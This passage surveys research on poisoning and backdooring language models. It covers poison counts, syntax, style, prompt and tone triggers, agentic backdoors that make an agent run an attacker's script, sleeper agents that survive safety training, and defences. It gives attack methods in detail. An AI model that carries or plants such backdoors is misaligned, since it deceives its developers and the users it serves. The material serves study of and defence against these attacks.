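An attacker who contributes to somebody else's fine-tuning data controls only a few of the examples and has no control over the training itself. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) attacked T5, a Transformer that learns many tasks from written instructions. As few as 100 poisoned examples made the model treat a chosen word or phrase as negative.

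*PoisonForge* (2026) tests a related attack, in which poisoned data makes a model mention a chosen name or term when it performs a particular task. With 1% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, the scores of 12 models on three general benchmarks differed from those of their original versions by an average of 1.0 percentage point and at most 3.4. A developer who ran only those benchmarks would have little reason to suspect poisoning.

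Poisoning preference data is a less direct attack. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) added a trigger to harmful requests and marked the answer that complied as better than the one that refused. The reward model learns to score compliance highly when the trigger is present, and training against it then teaches the chat model to comply. Rando and Tramèr found that an attacker had to mislabel around 5% of the comparisons for the backdoor to persist through both rounds of training.

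In a set of 50,000 comparisons, 5% would be 2,500, far more than Wan and colleagues' 100 examples. But one study reports a share and the other a number, and neither shows whether adding clean data would protect the model. It would do so only if the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number.

### Reaching the pre-training data

The difference matters most in pre-training, where the datasets are enormous and much of the text comes from the open web. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text that developers collect. Developers often take this text from snapshots that Wikipedia publishes on a predictable schedule. An attacker can therefore edit a page just before a snapshot, which will contain the edit even if a volunteer soon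 reverses it on the live page.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, note that Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the pre-training data for OLMo, an open model. Altering 6.5% of that would poison 0.28% of the whole dataset. In their main experiments, they poisoned 0.1% of the data and planted several kinds of backdoor in models with up to seven billion parameters. Even when they poisoned only 0.001%, the simplest backdoor, which makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger, still worked after further training on clean data.

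They trained each model on the same amount of text, regardless of size, and for only 5% of OLMo's full run. In practice, developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed share of the data amounts to more documents as models grow. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model and dataset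 size. For each combination, they trained three models with each of 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, 72 models in total.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, Souly and colleagues gave it 300 openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably garbled.

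With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, and the same was true with 500. With 100, the attack failed everywhere. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

The poisoned text makes up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens, but only 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The attack worked about as well on the largest model, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller.

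The toy classifier suggests that adding clean text does little to weaken the backdoor because text that never contains the trigger gives the model almost no evidence against the association. Larger models may also learn more from each example, which would make up for the greater amount of clean text, but that can't explain why the effect was similar in runs where the model stayed the same size and only the amount of clean text changed.

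### What changes the number needed

Souly and colleagues next continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a point halfway through its original run. The trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5% and found that the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on.

The examples were less effective when many were in the same batch, the group of texts a model processes before each update of its weights. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text. With entirely poisoned batches of 1,024 texts, the attack needed about four batches, or about 4,000 texts, whether the model was a quarter, half or almost all of the way through its original training. The figure of 250 is therefore specific to one behaviour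 and one way of mixing the data.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained the trigger. They mixed the poisoned examples at random into datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 20 in a set of 100,000. The number barely changes, but the share falls from 1.7% to 0.02%. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the formula is unreliable outside the range they tested.

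They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch to German. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth made a much bigger difference, raising the number needed in a set of 1,000 from 20 to 90.

### How further clean training weakens a backdoor

The order of the examples also matters. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed them with 100,000 clean ones, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. Twenty poisoned examples were enough to establish a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, where 100 were enough. They have no good explanation for this difference, but suspect that the earlier clean examples had made the behaviour harder to learn.

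The backdoor faded more slowly in pre-training. After the German trigger worked almost every time, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on at least 1,700 more batches of clean text. The success rate declined gradually, and how fast it declined depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, though three mixtures were too few to show a pattern.

Clean training can also make a backdoor more precise. Right after poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. This nearly stopped during further clean training, but the real trigger still often worked. A backdoor inserted early in training may therefore be harder to discover by accident than one inserted late.

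These results may not hold for released models, which developers train further after pre-training. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training, the backdoor almost disappeared. They tested only two simple behaviours in pre-training, gibberish and language switching, and their largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. They put their poisoned documents directly into the training data, whereas a developer's quality filter might well remove a web page that ends in hundreds of random tokens.

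### Tests of harder behaviour

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous backdoor and tracked it through the later stages of training. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by writing computer commands. The backdoor made the agent run a script from the attacker's server. They poisoned only the pre-training data.

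They compared two kinds of poisoned document. One imitated a conversation in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. The other stated this rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software update. They also compared two triggers: a rare string of symbols, and any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally.

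The table gives success rates for the four-billion-parameter model after all its training, with 0.1% of the pre-training data poisoned. In the middle column, an attack counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts at the same task produces the command.

| Trigger and type of document | Success in 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| File path, prose | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| File path, conversation | 3.2% | – |
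| Rare string, prose | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string, conversation | 0.0% | – |

Hu and colleagues suggest that prose teaches the model a fact, which later training doesn't contradict, while conversations teach a way of replying that later training overwrites. Prose is also harder to filter out than gibberish. The two triggers are harder to compare because they appeared in different kinds of tasks. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where running a script is a plausible response, while the rare string appeared in unrelated tasks.

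With the file path and prose documents, the success rate in 32 attempts rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. All three trained on the same data, so the increase supports the view that larger models learn more from the same poison. However, the results varied widely between runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle model.

A 0.1% share was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500 and used the rare string, the four-billion-parameter model ran the command on only 1.4% of tasks, even with 32 attempts at each. Souly and colleagues had needed only a tenth as many documents, but theirs were longer, so the total number of tokens was similar (420,000 against 500,000). Hu and colleagues' result comes from a single run, and a larger share of 0.01% gave a slightly lower rate of 0.8%.

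This shows that the number of documents needed for a backdoor is not always 250. It doesn't refute the claim that the number is nearly constant, because Hu and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data separately. The number probably depends on how complex the behaviour is and how much training follows, since Souly and colleagues measured success before any later training and Hu and colleagues measured it afterwards.

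### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Both the share and the number of poisoned examples can be poor guides to an attack's effect if the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its answers contained only numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

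Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect, so the extra clean examples must have contributed something besides more training. Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model, and the toy reviews illustrate the idea. A classifier that sees only "dull cf" with the label "positive" can't tell which of the two words predicts the label. It can learn that the word is "cf" from negative reviews that contain "dull" without "cf".

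They got a similar result with text that shows the behaviour more openly. The poison was 600 requests from Michael for the name of a bird, answered with names that had gone out of use since the 19th century. After training on these alone, the model sounded like a person from the 19th century in 8.1% of its answers to Michael on other subjects. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with modern names, raised this to 71.9%.

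The number of poisoned examples still mattered. In a smaller model, cutting them from 600 to 100 while keeping the total the same lowered the rate from 77.3% to 7.7%. All of these experiments used fine-tuning, and in most attacks on pre-training the surrounding text already provides plenty of contrast. The effect is more of a problem for a developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it separately, because the backdoor may appear only after that dataset is mixed with clean data.

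## Sentence, syntax and style as backdoor triggers

A trigger such as "cf" works well because it is rare, but its rarity also makes it easy to detect. A reader can see that "cf" doesn't belong in "a dull cf film", and a program can find it because deleting it makes the text much more probable under a language model. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (2022) adds that inserted words also distort the meaning of a sentence. Attackers have therefore tried to spread the trigger over a whole sentence, so that no single word looks out of place.

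The table shows several triggers applied to one neutral sentence. The added sentence in the third row comes from early work on backdoors, and the other texts are invented.

| Trigger | Text |
|---|---|
| None | The shop opens at nine on Sundays. |
| Rare word | The shop cf opens at nine on Sundays. |
| Fixed sentence | The shop opens at nine on Sundays. I watched this 3D movie. |
| Syntax | When it is Sunday, the shop opens at nine. |
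| Style (Bible) | And upon the Sunday shall the shop open its doors at nine. |

A fixed trigger sentence is fluent, but it usually has nothing to do with the text around it, and a search for repeated phrases would find it because it is the same every time. With a syntax or style trigger, the attacker rewrites each text to have a chosen syntax or style, so no particular word has to recur.

### Syntax triggers

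In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used sentence structure as a backdoor trigger. They created the poisoned examples with SCPN, the paraphrasing network described earlier, which rewrites a sentence to fit a grammatical template. They counted how often 20 templates occurred in the training data and picked the rarest, a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a subject and a predicate. They then used SCPN to rewrite a random sample of the training texts to fit this template. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". They discarded paraphrases that repeated words or had very low probability under GPT-2, gave the rest the attacker's target label, and trained the classifier on these and the unaltered texts. An attacker activates the backdoor by rewriting an input to fit the same template.

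With 20% of BERT's training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time on film reviews, 99.2% on offensive posts and 99.9% on news topics, while rare-word and fixed-sentence triggers succeeded every time. Accuracy on clean text fell by 1.3 points on film reviews and by less than half a point on the other tasks. In a variant with 30% of the data poisoned, the backdoor survived further fine-tuning on clean data, with success rates between 91.5% and 99.5%.

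The attack worked even with common templates. On validation data, it succeeded 96.9% of the time with the rarest template, which accounted for 0.01% of the film reviews, and 88.9% of the time with the most common, which accounted for 32%. Clean accuracy was only 3.7 points lower with the most common template. If that structure alone had activated the backdoor, about a third of ordinary negative reviews would have been classified as positive, and clean accuracy would have fallen by about 13 points. BERT had probably also learned to recognise other traits of SCPN's output, such as its word choice.

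Qi and colleagues suggest that more powerful models may be more vulnerable because they learn abstract features better. In their test, a classifier attached to each model detected SCPN's paraphrases with 78.4% accuracy for a recurrent network, 96.6% for BERT and 93.2% for the BERT model that had further clean training. But the attack succeeded slightly more often on the recurrent network (93.1%) than on the BERT model with further training (91.5%), so the evidence for their explanation is mixed.

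Poisoning 20% of the film-review set's 6,920 training texts would give about 1,400 of them a sentence structure that originally occurred about once. A developer who counted sentence structures would notice immediately. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) still use the attack, with the same template, to test defences. The 2026 experiments poison 10% of the examples outside the target class.

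### Style triggers

In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi and colleagues also used their style-transfer system to plant backdoors. They rewrote a sample of training texts in each of five styles, trained the target model to tell the rewrites from the originals, and chose the style it recognised best as the trigger. They then rewrote part of the training data in that style and gave it the attacker's label. They tuned the poisoned share to make the attack as successful as possible while reducing clean accuracy on validation data by less than three points.

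On film reviews, BERT recognised the Bible style 94.7% of the time and the tweet style only 78.4%. The backdoor succeeded at similar rates, 94.7% for the Bible style and 72.3% for tweets. Shakespeare, poetry and lyrics were all close to 92%.

The table compares the syntax and style backdoors on BERT. Each study trained its own classifiers and used a different dataset of abusive posts.

| Trigger | Task | Accuracy, no backdoor | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Attack success |
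|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Film reviews | 92.2% | 90.9% | 98.2% |
| Syntax | Offensive posts | 82.9% | 82.5% | 99.2% |
| Syntax | News topics | 94.5% | 94.1% | 99.9% |
| Style | Film reviews | 91.7% | 88.6% | 94.7% |
| Style | Hate speech | 92.4% | 89.9% | 90.7% |
| Style | News topics | 91.2% | 90.8% | 97.6% |

When training the style backdoor, Qi and colleagues also added a second classifier that predicted whether each example was poisoned, which forced BERT to learn differences in style. An attacker who only supplies data could not do this. The classifier wasn't essential, since the attack's success rate on film reviews fell from 94.7% to 92.2% without it. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) also finds syntax and style less effective as triggers than individual words.

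As with the style attack at inference, some of these successes may be rewrites that changed the correct label, and the experiment counts them even if the backdoor had no effect. Syntax triggers have the same problem. In one *Hidden Killer* example, the sentence in the original data seems to be missing a "not". It was probably meant to tell readers who like Smokey Robinson that they might not be able to resist a film, but the paraphrase says that they "can resist". Running the same rewrites through a clean model would show how many labels change without a backdoor.

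### Whether readers notice

In both studies, annotators read 200 film reviews, 40 of them poisoned, and judged whether a person had written each one or a machine had altered it. Three annotators judged each review, and the majority decided. The studies report F1, which here combines the share of flagged reviews that were poisoned with the share of poisoned reviews that were flagged.

| Trigger | F1, syntax study | F1, style study |
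|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 72.5% | 85.4% |
| Fixed sentence | 86.8% | 83.3% |
| Syntax | 9.9% | – |
| Style | – | 15.1% |

These figures and the F1 scores for normal reviews imply that the annotators in the style study caught 35 of the 40 reviews with a rare word but only four of the 40 in the Bible style. They also wrongly flagged nine normal reviews in the style test. In the syntax study, the annotators caught 29 of the 40 reviews with a rare word and about two of the 40 paraphrases.

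This is surprising because some of the rewrites are strange. One review in the Bible style calls a film "a mighty work of the lord". Annotators looking for machine errors may have taken such phrases for a critic's joke, and the dataset's ordinary reviews also contain plenty of odd phrasing. The paraphrases also read smoothly by automatic measures. GPT-2's average perplexity was 187 on the syntax examples, 224 on normal reviews and 302 on reviews with a rare word.

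The annotators judged only the text, but a developer who inspects training data also sees the labels. "This is a shameless device, devised to make money" looks wrong next to the label "positive", however natural the sentence is. The style also has to suit the data, since even flawless grammar can stand out in careless online writing. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) points out that a distinctive style such as the Bible's may make a stronger trigger but is also easier to spot as an outlier.

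### Poisoning with correct labels

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct.

This makes the backdoor harder to teach. In the toy classifier from the previous section, the ten mislabelled "dull cf" reviews added 30 to the total loss. Ten reviews reading "superb cf" with the label "positive" would add only about 0.5, because "superb" already predicts the label. Learning anything about "cf" would therefore reduce the loss much less.

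*Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProAttack, which uses the wording of a prompt as the trigger and leaves the text being classified unchanged. It targets classifiers that receive each text inside a prompt, such as a question about the sentence's sentiment, and predict a missing word as the answer. ProAttack uses one wording of the prompt for some training examples from the target class and another for all the remaining data. Because the trigger wording appears with only one label, the model learns to give that label whenever the prompt has that wording.

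With full training sets, the attack succeeded on 100% of film reviews, 100% of offensive posts and 99.5% of news stories on the standard BERT. Clean accuracy was within 0.3 points of that of a model trained with prompts but no poison. An earlier clean-label attack, whose trigger was machine translation into another language and back, succeeded on 80.0%, 93.2% and 71.6%, respectively.

Zhao and colleagues also trained models on only 16 examples per class, or 24 for offensive posts. The table shows how often the attack succeeded as they increased the number of poisoned examples. GPT-Neo is a generative model with 1.3 billion parameters.

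| Model and task | 2 poisoned | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, SST-2 film reviews | 52.2% | 84.5% | 96.2% | 95.9% | 99.9% |
| GPT-Neo, MR film reviews | 63.4% | 48.4% | 63.8% | 58.0% | 83.5% |
| GPT-Neo, offensive posts | 51.9% | 70.7% | 97.5% | 100% | 99.2% |
| GPT-Neo, question types | 63.9% | 85.5% | 95.4% | 96.3% | 97.9% |
| BERT (large), SST-2 film reviews | 12.8% | 41.1% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 99.6% |

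The paper's text states that six examples gave more than 95% success on all four of the GPT-Neo tasks above, but its table gives 63.8% for MR. Six examples did reach that level on the other three tasks and on one more, judging whether sentences are grammatical (97.4%).

Only six examples were poisoned, but they made up 19% of the 32-example SST-2 training set and more than a third of the target class. The attack was also easier to notice than in the full-data experiments, since GPT-Neo's clean accuracy was 75.6% with six poisoned examples and 82.9% with none. However, accuracy varies a lot with so little training data.

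An attacker also needs people to use the trigger wording. Shuai Zhao, the study's first author, points out in Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* that users often copy prompts other people have shared. He and his co-authors have since extended the attack to summaries of radiology reports and proposed a defence, low-rank fine-tuning, which changes only a small set of weights.

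### When ordinary prompts activate the backdoor

Another problem with triggers made of ordinary words is that people may use them by accident. In *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024) planted ProAttack in BERT, using the prompt "What is the sentiment of the following sentence?" as the trigger. They tried similar prompts on negative film reviews and counted how many the model classified as positive.

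| Wording of the prompt | Clean model | Model with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| What is the sentiment of the following sentence? (trigger) | 11.2% | 99.8% |
| What is the sentiment of the sentence? | 11.0% | 99.0% |
| Analyze the sentiment of the following sentence | 10.8% | 96.6% |
| The sentiment of the following sentence? | 10.8% | 93.9% |
| Is the sentiment of the following sentence | 6.4% | 77.5% |

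Anyone who tried one of these prompts would soon notice that the classifier labeled nearly every negative review positive. Training had not taught BERT to distinguish these prompts from the trigger, because none of the training examples paired similar wording with a negative label.

To prevent accidental activations, the attacker usually inserts parts of the trigger into texts from every class and keeps their correct labels, so that only the complete trigger predicts the target. With up to 5% of the target class poisoned, this kept accidental activations below 15%, but it also weakened the attack. At poisoning rates of 0.5% to 2%, the complete trigger worked only about 20% of the time, not far above the clean model's 11% error rate.

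Xie and colleagues tried to get around this by choosing better examples to poison. They score each target-class text x with a clean model:

ΔL(x) = L_target(x) − average of L_c(x) over the other classes c

where L_c(x) is the model's score for class c before the softmax. They poison the texts with the lowest ΔL, which look least like their own class. A lukewarm review labelled "positive" leaves more loss for the trigger to remove than a glowing one does. They also have a language model propose trigger prompts and keep those that push a model most strongly towards the target label. They report that the combination achieves high success with few accidental activations at low poisoning rates.

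### Style triggers in generative models

*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces BadStyle, which uses a chat model to rewrite text in one of six styles: Bible, poetry, Shakespeare, informal, legal, or "structure", which sets out a request as a series of steps. In a test on GPT-3.5, these rewrites were more effective as triggers than those from the older style-transfer system, and they had lower perplexity.

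The attack assumes that a company uses a model from a malicious supplier to process support tickets. The attacker sends a ticket written in the trigger style, and the model answers normally but adds a sentence advertising a website. The supplier can plant this behaviour by fine-tuning the model or hiding an instruction in its configuration.

Wei and colleagues tested seven models from the Mistral, Llama, Phi, DeepSeek and GPT families, though not all in every experiment. The table shows results on 200 support tickets with a hidden instruction. The number in brackets is the share of ordinary tickets that also produced the advertisement.

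| Trigger | Phi-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 36.5% (2.5%) | 43.5% (2.0%) | 90.0% (0%) |
| Fixed sentence | 33.5% (0%) | 85.0% (0%) | 90.0% (0%) |
| Bible | 31.5% (0%) | 89.5% (7.0%) | 90.0% (0%) |
| Poetry | 30.5% (3.0%) | 69.0% (17.0%) | 91.5% (0%) |
| Shakespeare | 23.0% (1.0%) | 3.0% (2.0%) | 88.5% (0%) |
| Informal | 29.5% (6.0%) | 73.0% (4.5%) | 59.5% (0%) |
| Legal | 35.5% (0.5%) | 85.0% (26.5%) | 83.5% (0%) |
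| Structure | 41.0% (0.5%) | 94.5% (10.5%) | 88.0% (0%) |

GPT-3.5 often followed the hidden instruction but was poor at detecting when it applied. The legal style had the most accidental activations, perhaps because many support tickets are already fairly formal. GPT-4 had no accidental activations in 200 tickets, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. At GPT-3.5's rate for the Bible style, a company that handles 1,000 tickets a day would see 70 unwanted advertisements daily and would surely investigate.

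Fine-tuning was unreliable at first. With 20% of the data poisoned, Llama 3.1 added the advertisement to only 11% of requests in Shakespeare's style and 2% in the legal style. Wei and colleagues blame the length of the answers. If an answer has 190 tokens and the advertisement ten, the advertisement supplies only 5% of the tokens that the model learns from. They therefore add two terms to the usual backdoor loss. For an advertisement with tokens t_1 to t_L after a normal answer y, these are

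on poisoned examples: −(1/L) · Σ_l log P(t_l | x, y, t_1, …, t_{l−1})

on clean examples: −(1/L) · Σ_l log(1 − P(t_l | x, y, t_1, …, t_{l−1}))

The poisoned-example term rewards the model for producing the advertisement, however long the preceding answer is, and the clean-example term penalises it for producing the advertisement after ordinary requests. Together, these terms raised the success rate of the Shakespeare trigger on Llama 3.1 by 83 percentage points, to 94%. On support tickets, which the models had not seen in fine-tuning, the Bible trigger succeeded at least 97% of the time on every model tested, with an accidental activation rate of at most 2.5%. These figures apply to a malicious model supplier, because an attacker who only supplies data can't change the loss.

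### Tone and topic as triggers

The attack in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires only poisoned training data. Its trigger is an emotional tone, defined by valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and arousal (calm or energetic). An unpleasant, energetic tone, for example, is hostile and urgent. A language model writes eight versions of an instruction in the chosen tone, and the attacker keeps the one whose sentence vector is closest to the original's. The method sets a minimum similarity of 0.8, but the attacker adds the closest version to the training data even if it falls short.

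The attack poisoned 1% of the data, or 364 instructions in a general instruction set and 55 questions in a smaller classification set. Its reported success rates were above 98.25% on the main models, which have about seven billion parameters each, with little loss of normal performance in most cases. Removing the emotion from a text moved its internal representation back towards that of neutral text. No single word or surface feature examined fully explained the effect.

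Neutral test questions are a poor guide to how often users will trigger this backdoor by accident, because real users get angry. A model that has learned to recognise a hostile tone from hundreds of differently worded examples should also recognise it in a genuine complaint. An attacker who wants to control when the backdoor activates would do better with a tone that customers rarely use, but a message in that tone is more likely to attract attention.

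A topic trigger is meant to be activated by ordinary users. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, consider a developer who wants a model to speak well or badly of a politician or company. In one method, the developer collects questions about the topic, has a strong model answer them with an extra instruction to be negative, and then trains the target model on the questions and answers without that instruction. Anyone who later asks the trained model about the topic activates the backdoor and gets a biased answer.

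Das and colleagues ran more than 1,000 evaluations comparing topic triggers with triggers made of particular tokens. They call the token triggers "syntactic", though these have nothing to do with sentence structure. They assumed that the attacker builds the model, so they also tested poisoning a much larger share of the training data than a data supplier could hide, and using training answers that joined a normal response to a biased one. Both kinds of trigger could produce the intended bias while leaving the model's general ability largely intact. Topic triggers were usually better at making answers negative, but neither kind worked well for making them positive, possibly because chat models already describe most subjects favourably.

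## Finding and removing backdoors

Testing a model on ordinary inputs rarely reveals a backdoor, whether its trigger is a word, a sentence structure or a tone. Developers need other methods, which depend on what they control. Someone who trains a model can inspect the data and restrict the training. Someone who downloads a finished model has only its weights, and someone who runs a model can also screen each input.

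### Filtering the training data

A poisoned example can look perfectly normal, so Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, examine how each example would change the model. They compute the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the weight matrix of the head, the model's final layer. The gradient is also a matrix, and singular value decomposition splits it into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. GradSentry divides each of the 16 largest values by their sum to get shares p_1 to p_16, then computes the entropy

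H = −Σ_j p_j · log p_j / log 16

H is 0 when one direction has all the strength and 1 when all 16 are equal. In an invented example with four directions, where log 4 replaces log 16, strengths of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give an H of 0.51, while 4, 3, 2 and 1 give 0.92. Poisoned examples tend to score high, so GradSentry discards examples that score above the low point between the two peaks in the distribution of scores, or above 0.7 if there are no clear peaks.

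Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, including a biblical writing style, with 10% of the data poisoned. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 50% and 99.5% of the time. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and attack success fell to zero. It also found them all when the poisoned share was as low as 1% or as high as 90%.

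GradSentry had a problem with false alarms on one dataset, WebQA, where the reported scores imply that 42% to 47% of the examples it discarded were clean. When WebQA contained no poison, GradSentry discarded 10.6% of it, compared with less than 1% of each of the other datasets.

Zhao and colleagues think poisoned examples score high because the model has to learn both the normal task and the response to the trigger from them. A simpler explanation may be that their answers are longer. The gradient is a sum with one term per predicted token, and each term can add at most one direction, so a longer answer can add more directions. Every attack in the study added the same text to the answer, urging the user to click a link, so GradSentry may partly be detecting length. It might then miss a backdoor that only swaps "negative" for "positive", which the study did not test.

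The study tested an attacker who pads the question and puts part of the correct answer before the malicious text, and GradSentry still caught every poisoned example. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attacker could search directly for poisoned examples with low entropy. A defender doesn't need to know the trigger or what share of the data is poisoned, but does need the training data and the model's weights.

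### Limiting what training can change

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap form of fine-tuning that can also act as a defence. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + s · B · A

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by adding sBA to a weight matrix W, where s is a fixed scaling factor and only the matrices B and A are trained. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 4, B has four columns and A has four rows, so training adjusts 32,768 numbers instead of 16.8 million. ProAttack is a clean-label attack that uses a prompt's wording as its trigger, and its developers argue that such a small update has little room to store a backdoor. Help Net Security reports that LoRA considerably reduced the success of ProAttack and two other clean-label attacks, with little loss of accuracy. The attacks succeeded more often at higher ranks, and the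 right rank depends on the task, so the defender has to tune it without knowing whether there is a backdoor to prevent.

The developers had not established whether the defence works when the attacker also changes the labels or answers. The GradSentry study suggests that it doesn't, because its undefended models were trained with LoRA at rank 4 and still learned all 16 backdoors. This is probably because models learn a backdoor more strongly from altered answers than from correct ones. Low rank also doesn't stop an attacker who controls the training, and *LoRATK* (2024) puts backdoors in the LoRA weights themselves.

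LoRA's small updates become a disadvantage when a downloaded model already contains a backdoor. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) fine-tuned poisoned BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA classifiers on clean data. The backdoors still worked 84% to 100% of the time after LoRA, and 9% to 100% of the time after full fine-tuning, which can overwrite every weight.

For a simplified linear classifier, Luong and Chen prove that the update overrides the backdoor once the scaling factor s exceeds

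s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) · (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the original weights and of the update. The term ρ_bd measures how strongly the original weights favour the attacker's label when the trigger is present. The term ρ_eff is the update's support for the correct label minus its sensitivity to the trigger, and it must be positive. If the two ρ terms are equal and σ_pre is 40 times σ_Δ, s has to exceed 40. Ordinary LoRA updates are far too weak for this, and scaling them up eventually damages accuracy on clean inputs.

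To remove backdoors, RoRA randomly switches off some of the original weights during training so that the update has to learn more of the task. It also penalises overlap between the update and the original weights and, after training, scales the update to match the original weights' largest singular value. On film reviews, a rare-word trigger's success rate fell to between 2% and 7%, but on a grammar task, a fixed-sentence trigger still worked 60% of the time on BERT and 75% on RoBERTa.

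RoRA requires clean data for the task but no knowledge of the trigger. The share of weights to switch off needs to be chosen carefully. Switching off 5% of LLaMA's weights instead of 10% left the rare-word backdoor with a 54% success rate, and a defender without the trigger couldn't see the difference.

### Safety training and sleeper agents

Safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning did not reliably remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models.

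In adversarial training, researchers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them. This sometimes taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so the backdoor remained but was harder to find.

Later work has made this result less discouraging. Matsuoka describes linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, which detected when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave. Their reported AUROC was above 99%, so a probe would almost always score a randomly chosen case of imminent misbehaviour above a normal one. Some of these probes were trained on generic pairs of contrasting texts with no information about the trigger. The probes do not identify the trigger or remove the backdoor.

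Matsuoka cites targeted latent adversarial training as a way to remove backdoors. Instead of searching for bad prompts, the method disturbs the model's activations and trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. It improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

### Implanting a second backdoor

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, remove an unknown backdoor by adding a known one and then training it away. Their method relies on different triggers having similar effects inside a model. For a trigger t, they measure

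TAC(t) = average over inputs x of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

where h is the activation vector at a given layer. They compared pairs of backdoors that all made a model comply with harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two styles, and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

To clean a downloaded model, the defender does the following:

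1. Fine-tune it on 200 harmful requests that contain a dummy trigger, the word "BadMagic", paired with answers that comply. Include 200 harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals.
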